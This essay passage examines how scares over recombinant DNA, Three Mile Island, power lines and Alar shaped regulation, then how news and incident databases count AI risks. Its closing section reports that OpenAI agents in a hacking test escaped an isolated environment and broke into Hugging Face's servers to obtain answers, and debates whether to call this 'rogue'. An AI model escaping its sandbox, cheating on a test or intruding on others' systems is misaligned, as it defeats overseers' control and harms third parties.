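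Reporters at that point often let one side declare the matter closed. When religious leaders called for public control of the technology in the summer of 1980, the *New York Times* responded by quoting researchers. Malcolm Martin, who had worked on the polyoma experiments, said of the old safety debate that "nobody gives a hoot any more".

Parts of the oversight system remained after the fear had faded. The committee took on a new role in the mid-1980s, reviewing proposals to put genes into patients, and in 1990 it was still using the 1976 definition of recombinant DNA. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that regulators still held some genetically engineered plants to stricter standards than conventionally bred plants, whose genetic changes nobody had identified. Downs expected agencies to survive the excitement that created them. This committee did, but with few of its original duties, which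 his theory does not predict.

### Whether the caution was worth it

Walters considers the caution prudent. He argues that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and that the episode set the research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He does not show how he reached that figure, and he was assessing a system in which he had served. Berg and Singer add that scientists gained from their frankness, because officials trusted them and Congress passed no restrictive law. But without the scientists' own warning, Congress might never have considered such a law.

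Watson took the opposite view. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", as quoted in the history magazine Distillations, and said scientists should be ashamed of it. The outcome supports him. He and the others who voted against the Asilomar statement could also point to real burdens, such as experiments that stalled for lack of a P3 or P4 laboratory. Fredrickson estimated that from 1976 to 1978 he spent at least half his time as NIH director on the subject. But a harmless outcome doesn't prove that the precautions were foolish when scientists took them. Fredrickson thought Asilomar should be judged without hindsight, ignoring both the benefits that followed and the absence of accidents. By that standard, Watson needed evidence that was available in 1975. Anderson's work on K-12 provided some and deserved more attention than it got, but it did not cover tumour viruses.

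Other critics thought that the wrong people had made the decisions. During Asilomar, Science for the People circulated an open letter that the bacterial geneticist Jonathan Beckwith had helped write. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The NIH put a scientist who was doing some of the most disputed experiments in charge of drafting its guidelines. According to Time, Jonathan King of MIT compared him to the chairman of General Motors writing the rules for safety belts. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist at Asilomar, regretted the absence of ecologists "with a global point of view".

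Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, acknowledge that they deliberately left ethics and law off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because uses such as altering human genes seemed remote. The critics' case does not depend on whether the bacteria were dangerous, so the findings from Falmouth and the polyoma mouse experiments could not refute it. Their case also had practical consequences. The NIH could bind only the researchers it funded, and the biologist Clifford Grobstein, in his book *A Double Image of the Double Helix* (1979), called the resulting policy "incomplete and unstable", because he expected universities to stop obeying rules that their industrial competitors could ignore. The NIH loosened the rules before his prediction could be tested.

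The Cambridge board is the best evidence on the critics' side. Many scientists had feared that lay people would ban research they did not understand, but the board, which was made up of lay people, studied the question and let the research proceed. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, later wrote a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy*.

In 1939, as Peterson notes, a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Distillations' two-part podcast for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, is therefore too generous in presenting the 1974 moratorium as the first time scientists had stopped to consider the ramifications of their work. The biologists did go further than the physicists, because they gave up experiments as well as publications, and they did so in front of reporters.

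## Three Mile Island, power lines and Alar

The biologists who raised the alarm over recombinant DNA later helped to withdraw it, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Three other American scares were over the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, power lines, and Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. Reassuring findings came out in all three cases, but they did little to undo the rules that followed the scares.

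### The hydrogen bubble

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979. *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, describes the sequence. The main feedwater pumps stopped and a relief valve stuck open, although the control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. Unaware of this, the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

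By Friday, Governor Richard Thornburgh had advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That evening Walter Cronkite, one of the country's most trusted news anchors, said in a broadcast quoted by PBS that "the world has never known a day quite like today" and warned that a meltdown was possible. He did not know that a partial meltdown had already happened on Wednesday.

The scare about an explosion came next. Steam had reacted with the hot metal around the fuel to make hydrogen, which collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, so the danger depended on how fast radiation was splitting the cooling water and releasing oxygen into the bubble. Roger Mattson and other specialists at the NRC's headquarters estimated that the bubble was 5 percent oxygen, enough to burn, and was gaining about one percentage point a day. By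 their figures, it would reach 11 percent in six days and could then detonate. On Saturday evening the Associated Press, citing NRC sources, reported that the bubble might become explosive. Worried residents called county emergency offices all night.

Victor Stello, an NRC official at the plant, caught the error. Reactors of this type normally run with some free hydrogen in the cooling water, which combines with any oxygen that radiation releases to form water, so oxygen could not build up. Stello explained this on Sunday morning to Harold Denton, who led the NRC's team at the site. Shortly before President Carter landed at Harrisburg at 1 p.m., Mattson presented the headquarters estimate in an airport hangar, and Stello told him he was crazy. Denton had to brief the president a few minutes later, while his two experts still disagreed. Mattson and his colleagues spent the early afternoon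 phoning other specialists, including some at the reactor makers Westinghouse and General Electric, and by three o'clock they accepted that Stello was right.

The NRC announced nothing that day. Shortly before 4 p.m., three of its commissioners were still discussing whether Thornburgh should evacuate everyone within two miles, until the chairman, by telephone from the plant, assured them there was no danger. Nobody told the governor about the miscalculation. On Monday morning Denton reported a "dramatic decrease in bubble size" and said his assumption about oxygen had been "too conservative". He never said outright that the NRC had been wrong. Mattson later testified that officials had agreed beforehand to be vague because they "had to save some wiggle room in order to preserve credibility".

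Roberts (1979), in *Bubble Shrinks-Maybe*, faithfully passed on the hedged message in the Harrisburg *Patriot*, reporting that the bubble might be less explosive than officials had feared and that Denton would not say whether residents might still have to leave. The NRC had found its error within a day of the first alarming story and published a sort of correction the next morning, but readers could not have learned from it that the explosion had never been possible. The reporter was not to blame. The experts had just made a serious mistake and were understandably afraid to sound certain again, so frightened people got the good news late and in a weak form.

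### What the inquiries found, and the rules that stayed

Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and asked it, among other things, whether the public had been well informed. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the public had not been, but put much of the blame on the people who had briefed the press. The plant's owner had played the accident down on the first day. Later in the week the NRC gave out exaggerated stories. Some spokesmen lacked technical knowledge, and those who had it often spoke in jargon. To reduce the confusion, the authorities told several other sources to stop talking, so reporters could not check one account against another.

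The Kemeny Commission thought the amount of coverage was justified and most of it was reasonably balanced, apart from a few irresponsible reports and some sensational pictures. Its main criticism of journalists was that even those from the national media often did not understand what officials told them. Many of their stories about radiation releases were too garbled to be useful. It also noted that the public had not learned the full extent of the estimated damage to the core. When engineers were able to look inside the reactor in the 1980s, they found that about half of the core had melted. The early accounts had therefore overstated the danger of an explosion and understated the damage that had already occurred.

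Good estimates of the radiation were available early. In a memo to an NRC commissioner on 4 April, *Denton's 3:30 P.M. Press Conference*, Gibbon (1979) reported that staff put the largest possible dose at 85 millirem, for someone who had stood unshielded at the plant's north gate around the clock. The NRC now puts the maximum dose at the site boundary at less than 100 millirem, about what local people receive from natural sources in a year. The average dose for the two million people in the area was about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, among others, concluded that the release had negligible effects on physical health. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the NEI, the industry's trade association, cites more than a dozen epidemiological studies in support.

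After Three Mile Island, the NRC revised its requirements for plant equipment, control rooms, operator training and staffing. Plants had to notify the agency immediately of significant events and hold regular emergency drills with state and local authorities. At least two NRC inspectors now live near each plant and work only there. The agency also moved its enforcement staff into a separate office, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its members.

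The low doses were not a good reason to reverse these changes, because the reforms dealt with the stuck valve, the misleading instruments and the confused operators, all of which the inquiry had confirmed. The accident kept its signal value because the failure was real, even though it did little harm. The effect of the news coverage is harder to determine. A partial meltdown would probably have led to stricter rules even if the press had been calm throughout. The NRC had already authorised resident inspectors in 1977, before the accident, so the accident helped to expand an existing programme, much as research on focusing events would predict. That week's public confusion is more likely to have influenced the emergency drills.

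Officials began a serious effort to loosen the system only after more than four decades. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal NRC proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, and emergency preparedness inspection hours by 56 percent, while keeping the resident inspectors. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal that July. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described another proposal, which would cover existing plants as well as new ones. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the first major change to become final lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects.

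These proposals come from a presidential order to speed up licensing as demand for electricity rises, not from any new finding about 1979. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the inspection cuts by saying that these inspections find few problems because plant owners now run the inspected programmes well. But that record may only mean that the precautions work, as with the biologists' years of harmless experiments. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

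### Power lines

Engineers could eventually open the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, but the power-line scare concerned an invisible exposure that almost everyone in the country had. It began with a statistical pattern in Denver, which Nancy Wertheimer, an epidemiologist, and Ed Leeper, a physicist, reported in a 1979 study. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the study compared 344 Denver children who had died of cancer between 1950 and 1973 with 344 living children of the same ages. The researchers classified the electrical wiring near each child's home as "high current" or "low current". A house within 40 metres of thick primary wires, for instance, counted as high current.

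The children who had died were two to three times as likely to have lived in high-current homes. But Wertheimer and Leeper had estimated magnetic fields from the wiring without measuring them inside the homes, and busy streets with heavy wiring may differ from quiet ones in traffic, income and many other ways. A second Denver study, published by David Savitz and colleagues in 1988, found a weaker association.

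Science News' *Electric-Power Lines Linked with Cancer* (1979) reported the first study on 21 April, less than four weeks after Three Mile Island, but the national alarm came ten years later. The best-known writer behind the alarm was Paul Brodeur, who published a series on the hazards of electromagnetic fields in the *New Yorker* in June 1989 and followed it with "The Calamity on Meadow Street" in July 1990. According to IEEE (2024), the engineers' professional association, his 1993 book *The Great Power-Line Cover-Up* reprinted that article and two later ones with minor changes. The Los Angeles Times' *A Link Between Power Lines and Cancer?* (1993) reviewed the book sceptically. Brodeur argued that experts at leading medical schools and several federal departments had colluded with the electricity industry to hide the danger, but the reviewer was convinced only that Brodeur believed this.

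In Entman's terms, Brodeur had supplied a complete frame, with a cause, a culprit and a reason to distrust reassurance. A reader who accepted it could take any official finding that the fields were harmless as more evidence of the cover-up. This may help explain why later reviews did not end the argument, although the reviews had weaknesses of their own.

By December 1990, Los Angeles Times (1990) reported, the worry had spread from power lines to electric blankets and computer screens, parents were anxious about schools beneath transmission towers, and the mere suggestion of a hazard could lower the value of a house. Manufacturers rewired electric blankets to reduce the field by 95 percent. Some experts recommended "prudent avoidance", or limiting exposure where it was cheap and easy to do so, without waiting for proof of harm. In 1993 California's utilities commission adopted such a policy,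 under which companies would spend up to about 4 percent of the cost of a new project on reducing its fields.

No federal standard limits the fields from power lines in homes or workplaces, according to the archived help page *Frequent Questions*. Six states have limits, which the website EMFs.info lists. Most are for electric fields, which can give people small shocks under a line, but the cancer studies concerned magnetic fields, which only Florida and New York limit. Florida allows 15 microtesla at the edge of the land beneath a 230-kilovolt line and 20 for a 500-kilovolt line, and New York allows 20. When researchers later pooled the childhood leukaemia studies, they found an association at average exposures above about 0.4 microtesla, roughly a fortieth of the permitted levels. So even these two states' limits would not protect children if the feared hazard were real. The limits mostly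 kept new lines from producing stronger fields than existing ones did.

Scientists then spent most of a decade looking for the hazard. Congress created a research programme with an authorised budget of about $46 million in federal and matching private money, according to the Virginia Department of Health. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) added $14.5 million. Separately, the Department of Energy had asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, to review the evidence on cancer, reproduction, learning and behaviour. The council's committee concluded in October 1996 that the evidence did not show household fields to be a danger to health. But it accepted that children with leukaemia had lived near high-current wiring somewhat more often than other children, and it could not explain why.

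The NIEHS reviewers were less reassuring. EMFs.info's *National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (U.S.), 1999* records that 19 members of its working group voted to call the fields "possibly carcinogenic", 9 thought the evidence too poor to classify, and 1 chose "probably not carcinogenic". The institute's final report, in 1999, said the fields could not be recognised as "entirely safe" but that there was too little evidence for aggressive regulation. EHS Today's *Weak Evidence of Cancer Link to Electric, Magnetic Fields* quotes its judgement that the probability of a real hazard was "currently small". FindLaw's *New Government Report On Possible Links of EMF to Adverse Health Effects* objected that this made earlier reviewers' consensus less clear. Kenneth Olden, the director of NIEHS, wrote to Congress that some advocacy groups wanted complete exoneration and others a more serious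 indictment.

In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), also classified these magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The label describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of any risk, and IARC applies it when studies of people suggest a link but chance or bias could explain the results. A headline writer could therefore report the same decision as either "possible cancer risk" or "no proof of harm". A brochure from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, quotes a later WHO statement that there is no evidence to conclude that low-level fields are harmful.

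These findings supported federal officials in doing nothing, but did not lead the states to repeal their policies. California's commission reaffirmed its policy in 2006. A partly reassuring review is very unlikely to overturn prudent avoidance, because the policy never depended on proof and a small remaining doubt is enough to justify a small expense. Prudent avoidance may also have sustained some of the worry, since people in some experiments became more concerned when they read about precautions.

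Journalists still disagree about how far the coverage was responsible. *A Fresh Look at Power Lines, Cancer and the Dread-to-Risk Ratio* (Revkin, 2014) endorsed a documentary by the news organisation Retro Report. The documentary found nothing in recent science approaching a public health concern, and ample evidence that the early stories had a lasting effect on perceptions. Discover's *Annals of Amplification in Journalism* traces later fears of mobile phones and wifi to the 1979 study and Brodeur's articles. Microwave News (2014), a newsletter that has long taken the danger seriously, objected to Revkin's dismissal of the risk. The claim of a lasting effect is plausible but hard to test, because people who stayed worried may have been remembering Brodeur, or may have heard that two scientific bodies had refused to call the fields safe.

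### Alar

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun to act against Alar before the famous broadcast. Alar was Uniroyal's trade name for daminozide, a chemical that apple growers used to keep fruit on the tree longer and make it firmer and redder. When processors heated treated apples to make juice or sauce, some of the daminozide broke down into UDMH. The EPA proposed a ban in 1985 because mice given these chemicals had developed tumours. Its scientific advisers judged the studies inadequate, so the agency dropped the plan and required new tests. On 1 February 1989, after early results again showed tumours in mice, the EPA announced that it would move to end Alar's use on food, but growers could keep using it during the long legal process.

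On 26 February the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told an audience of tens of millions that Alar was the "most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". The segment drew on *Intolerable Risk*, a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The NRDC's public relations firm had arranged for CBS to have the story first. Apple sales fell, and schools in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago took apples off their menus.

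The EPA estimated that a lifetime of eating treated apples would cause about 45 extra cancers per million people. The NRDC estimated about 240 per million for the average small child, from exposure before the age of six alone. The NRDC's figure was higher partly because it used a newer survey, in which young children ate more fruit, and gave more weight to exposure early in life. But the NRDC also took its estimate of UDMH's potency from the older mouse studies, which the EPA's advisers had rejected. Critics attacked the newer tests too, because the researchers had given some mice doses so high that many died of poisoning.

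In March the EPA and two other federal agencies announced that apples were safe to eat, although the EPA still wanted Alar off the market. These positions were consistent, because a lifetime risk of 45 in a million is far too small to justify throwing away a bag of apples, but well above the one in a million that regulators commonly treat as negligible. Many parents must have found them contradictory, and to see why they weren't, readers needed the numbers and an explanation of them. *Alar and Apples* (Friedman et al., 1996) analysed a large set of newspaper articles and found that they generally gave readers too little information about the risk to judge it for themselves. The study didn't cover television, so it cannot show how *60 Minutes* affected its viewers, but it suggests that newspapers missed a chance to put the broadcast in proportion.

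Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States in June 1989, and the EPA cancelled the registration for those uses later that year. The broadcast probably ended these uses sooner, since the EPA's own process would have taken much longer, but it did not start that process. In 1996 Congress made a broader change by passing the Food Quality Protection Act, which required the EPA to give children extra protection when it set limits for pesticides. The law drew heavily on a National Research Council study of children's diets, which Congress had requested in 1988, before the broadcast.

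People still disagree about whether Alar was a false alarm. Kuran and Sunstein include it among their costly cascades, and British government advisers concluded in 1989 that it posed no risk to consumers, even to children who ate a great deal of treated fruit. But Elliott Negin argued in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 1996 that the scare had been real, and the EPA continued to call UDMH a probable human carcinogen even after later tests lowered its estimate of the risk. Much of the dispute is about which claim to judge. The claim that children were in urgent danger from apples was false, but the evidence from mice supports, though not conclusively, the claim that a growth chemical with no health benefit carried a small, avoidable risk of cancer.

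Apple growers in Washington State sued CBS over their losses. In 1995 a federal appeals court ruled against them because they had not produced enough evidence that the broadcast was false. The ruling did not establish that Alar caused cancer in people. But the belief that it had been a false alarm led about a dozen states to make it easier for producers to sue anyone who wrongly called their food unsafe, so the lasting new restriction in those states was on people who issue warnings.

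### The cases compared

| Scare | First reports | Later inquiry | Rules that followed | Did the finding change them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bubble, 1979 | The bubble might explode | NRC staff found within a day that it could not | None from the bubble alone | No rule to change; it ended talk of a wider evacuation |
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Minimised at first, then fears of meltdown and radiation | Serious core damage, very small doses | New rules on training, equipment, drills and inspection | No; loosening began decades later for other reasons |
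| Power lines, 1979 onwards | Wiring linked to childhood cancer; later, claims of a cover-up | Hazard unproven and probably small, with some doubt left | Limits in a few states and prudent avoidance; no federal limit | It supported federal inaction, but state rules stayed |
| Alar, 1989 | Apples carried a potent carcinogen | Lower risk estimate, still disputed | Withdrawal from food use; later, food-disparagement laws | No; Alar did not return to food |

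In the table, lasting rules follow alarm in three out of four rows, but this is not a reliable estimate of the usual rate. Historians, lawyers and journalists remember these scares partly because rules, lawsuits and arguments followed. An alarm that frightened people for a week and led to nothing would have left them little to write about. If there had been 200 alarms in these years and only ten had led to new rules, the true rate would be one in twenty, but a list of the famous ones could still suggest that alarm nearly always produces oversight.

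To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to list scares as they first appeared, perhaps by taking every front-page health warning in a sample of newspapers, and follow every one for some years. The list should include warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, which tend to appear in histories of public health rather than collections of scares. The hydrogen bubble is in the table only because it formed during a real accident. If NRC staff had made the same miscalculation about an undamaged reactor and corrected it two days later, few people would remember it.

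## Content studies of news about AI risks and incidents

Researchers can use content analysis, the systematic coding of news texts by people or software, to list alarms as they were first published, including those since forgotten. They first choose the outlets, dates and search terms. A search for "artificial intelligence" misses stories that mention only ChatGPT, and a sample of free websites misses paywalled newspapers. They then write a codebook with a rule for each judgement, such as what makes a headline alarming, and at least two people apply it separately to the same articles.

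If the coders often disagree, the coding rule is too vague to measure anything. But raw agreement can overstate how reliable the coders are. Suppose each coder marks 10 headlines in 100 as alarming. Even if both chose at random, they would agree on about 82 headlines, nearly all of which both would mark as not alarming. If they actually agree on 90, that is less than half of the possible improvement on chance: (90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.44. This figure is called Cohen's kappa, and most researchers would want a much higher one before relying on the coding.

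Software can code far more articles than people can, but researchers first have to check it against a sample coded by hand. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of articles the model puts in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of articles belonging in the category that the model finds). A macro-averaged F1 is the mean across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A high score means the model reproduces the human coders' judgements, including any mistakes.

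Content analysis establishes what outlets printed. It cannot establish which stories people read or what they believed afterwards, which takes experiments and surveys.

### Which AI risks the news covers

In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, the director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, found little support in the research for many computer scientists' complaint that the press is obsessed with killer robots. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the institute had found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found much the same, and a review of 30 studies found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. Company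 spokesmen had similarly become the main sources for American reporting on recombinant DNA by the end of the 1970s. Most of these AI studies, however, predate the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined only negative news about AI. They used GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, to find English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Forty search terms returned 921,057 links, and they kept the 178,172 from outlets on a list of recognised news sites. They were able to download 31,252 of these articles. The rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages, so the sample leans towards free news.

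GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, did most of the coding. The researchers first marked 300 articles by hand and found that 77 percent described some effect of AI, good or bad. GPT-4o identified which articles did so with a macro F1 of 0.82, compared with about 0.44 for a program that answered yes every time. It then summarised 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles and sorted them into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. On 300 effects that the researchers had sorted themselves, it scored 0.90.

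Emphasis on the three largest categories differed by country. The figures are percentages of each country's articles, and one article can count in several columns.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
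| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. Significance is fairly easy to reach with thousands of articles, especially since newspapers often reprint the same agency story and the test would count each copy as separate evidence.

A story about a runaway agent would fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in about a fifth of articles in Israel and the United States and in fewer elsewhere. That category is very broad. In the United States, its coverage tended to concern unreliable products in left-leaning outlets, such as chatbots with guardrails that users could easily break, and extinction or loss of control in right-leaning ones. Two outlets could therefore have identical scores while covering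 quite different risks.

Allaham and colleagues took their political labels for 69 American outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets covered malicious use in 43.1 percent of their articles and discrimination in 36.1 percent, more than any other group. Their coverage of discrimination was often about discrimination against conservatives or governments using AI to promote "woke" ideas. They covered socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7 percent of their articles, compared with 40.2 percent for centre-right outlets. Right-leaning outlets published about 460 of the 7,893 American articles (5.8 percent), so one or two prolific outlets could have shaped these results.

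The choice of categories also strongly affects how risks rank. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, sorted 42,853 news articles from 27 countries over the same period into six categories. Societal risks came first, existential risks fifth and environmental risks last. In the six-country study, environmental harm shares a category with inequality and other economic effects, and that category came first. A reader who saw only one of the rankings could conclude that the press neglects AI's environmental harms, or that it dwells on them.

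Both samples end in October 2024, so they describe the coverage that readers were used to before the incidents of 2026.

### What incident databases count

Researchers who study AI incidents, rather than AI news in general, usually use databases that draw mostly on the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its data from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story into an "event". The monitor then identifies incidents and hazards among the events that involve AI.

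In February 2026 the OECD published *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes' share of the coverage grew, some rose and fell, and some declined. A theme's share can fall even when the number of stories about it rises. For example, if stories about privacy rose from 20 to 30 while all incident stories rose from 100 to 300, privacy's share would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent.

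The overall trend in incidents also depends on whether one looks at their number or their share of AI news. At a conference in Singapore in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in the news was rising but that their rate, relative to all AI events in the news, was stable. On the monitor's website, the OECD goes further and says that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Neither statement implies that AI has become safer, because a large increase in stories about new products and stock prices would lower the share even if more people were being hurt.

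Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), three business students at George Washington University, used software to group reports in the AI Incident Database by similar wording. The database published their study, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*. Reports from 2015 and 2016 dealt mainly with robots, self-driving cars, and racist and sexist search results. By 2019 coverage had shifted from robot mishaps to systems that affected many people, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged. Self-driving cars formed a clear cluster throughout.

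The students noted that the number of reports fell in 2022 only because the database had taken in fewer of them, and they warned that nobody could work out the total number of incidents from the database. They also named the axes of their map themselves after seeing where the reports fell on it, so "broad" and "targeted" are their interpretation rather than a measurement. Each point on the map is a report, so a single much-discussed crash may account for dozens of points.

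Editors' choices also affect the count. In its roundup for May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database noted that a deliberate search had found locally reported cases that might otherwise have been missed, and warned readers not to treat its groupings as a measure of how often harms occur. Atherton, who works on the database, told Time that people submit only some of the incidents that journalists cover.

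This makes the evidence circular. When journalists write more about AI incidents, the databases grow, and lawmakers and other journalists then cite that growth as evidence that incidents are becoming more common. The databases can't show whether they are. In a hypothetical year with 1,000 incidents, journalists report 5 percent of them, or 50. The next year, the number reported would double to 100 if journalists covered 10 percent of another 1,000 incidents, or if they covered 5 percent of 2,000.

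| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2: more reporting | Year 2: more incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that journalists report | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Incidents in the database | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| All AI events in the news | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents as a share of AI news | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A reader with only the last three rows could not tell the two versions of the second year apart. Dividing by the volume of AI news doesn't help, because the stable 0.5 percent is consistent with both versions.

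Comparing two AI incident databases would be a poor way to estimate the total number of incidents. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two separate catches, and the fewer animals appear in both, the larger the estimate. But both databases mostly contain incidents that journalists found newsworthy, so they would overlap heavily and the estimate would be too low. Reports that companies must file with regulators would be a better check because they don't depend on an editor's interest. The European Union and California now require some such reports but, as Time notes, only for the most serious cases.

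### "Rogue", "escaped" and the AP's guidance

Counting topics also misses word choice, which journalists and AI researchers argued about through much of 2026. Many newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, which added its first chapter on AI in August 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir announced that writers should avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics, avoid gendered pronouns, and remember that the people who build them have biases and aims. In May 2026 the AP added an entry on AI agents that tells writers to explain what the technology is doing in the case at hand, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). On 23 September, two months after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the AP put its advice more bluntly on X, writing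 that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand".

In January 2026 Reuters asked xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, about sexualised images of children that Grok had generated. The press office replied only "legacy media lies". A user had asked Grok to write a heartfelt apology, and Reuters apparently mistook the result for a company statement. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) found that Newsweek, CNBC and the Guardian then ran stories about an apology or fixes that xAI had never announced. Reuters later amended its story.

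The more common objection to calling AI agents "rogue" is that the word obscures who is to blame. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's wifi by remembering how passwords had worked on an earlier holiday. She argues that nobody would call that child rogue, and that journalists who use such words for software are borrowing the companies' own language and hiding flaws that people designed into the software. Her comparison works better for motives than for consequences, since the child joined a network meant for guests while the agents broke into another company.

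A technology law scholar makes a related argument in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* that "rogue" suggests the companies could have done little, even though computer scientists have known for decades that software without specified limits will try every route to its goal. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of agent "civilizations" and agents that "sacrificed" themselves. Neither of the two long investigations Patel was explaining mentions civilizations. Olson thought the dramatic language drew attention away from OpenAI, which had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act.

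Computer scientists have long worried about applying words like "understand" to programs. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that colleagues who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" were assuming what they had to prove. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

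Experts who knew the facts of the Hugging Face case still disagreed about whether the agent had "gone rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, an article for Scientific American, quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who said it had not, because it did what it was asked, albeit by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malice. Hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Rowan Howard-Jones, who helped to investigate a later case involving Chinese agents, uses a similar definition in Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*. She wrote that if she asks an agent for her bank balance and forgets to supply her login details, it shouldn't hack the bank.

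Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree mainly about what counts as the task. Most readers who see "rogue" in a headline will not have Hobbhahn's definition in mind, which is a good reason for reporters to avoid the word or explain it. "Escaped" is easier to defend because it describes where the software went without implying a motive. OpenAI had meant the test environment to be isolated, and an agent found a way out. "Escaped" would be wrong if there had been no boundary or the agent had permission to cross it.

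But mechanical language can mislead too. In late July Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that many sceptics argued about definitions to avoid the subject. He had once seen value in resisting humanlike terms, because they can excuse the people responsible. He now thought that the laboratories are responsible for their models but do not fully control them. The agents broke in because OpenAI had trained them to achieve objectives, and they were going to ever greater lengths to do so.

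The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that the breach came from a test of an AI system "that went awry". This is accurate and attributes nothing human to the software, but it is so general that it could describe any technical failure. A reporter could instead write that OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, broke out of an isolated environment and into another company's servers to get the answers. That wording tells readers that the agents pursued a goal in a way nobody at OpenAI had intended, without attributing feelings or rebellion to them.

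*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects replies from several people at AI companies who rejected the AP's post. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident metaphysical claims. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally, and that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can resolve Millennium Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Their employers gain if customers believe that AI understands them, but Rozenshtein's doubt is reasonable because the AP presented a disputed philosophical claim as settled, and its practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. Reporters can explain what a system does,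 how well it works, who built it and whom it may affect without deciding whether it thinks.

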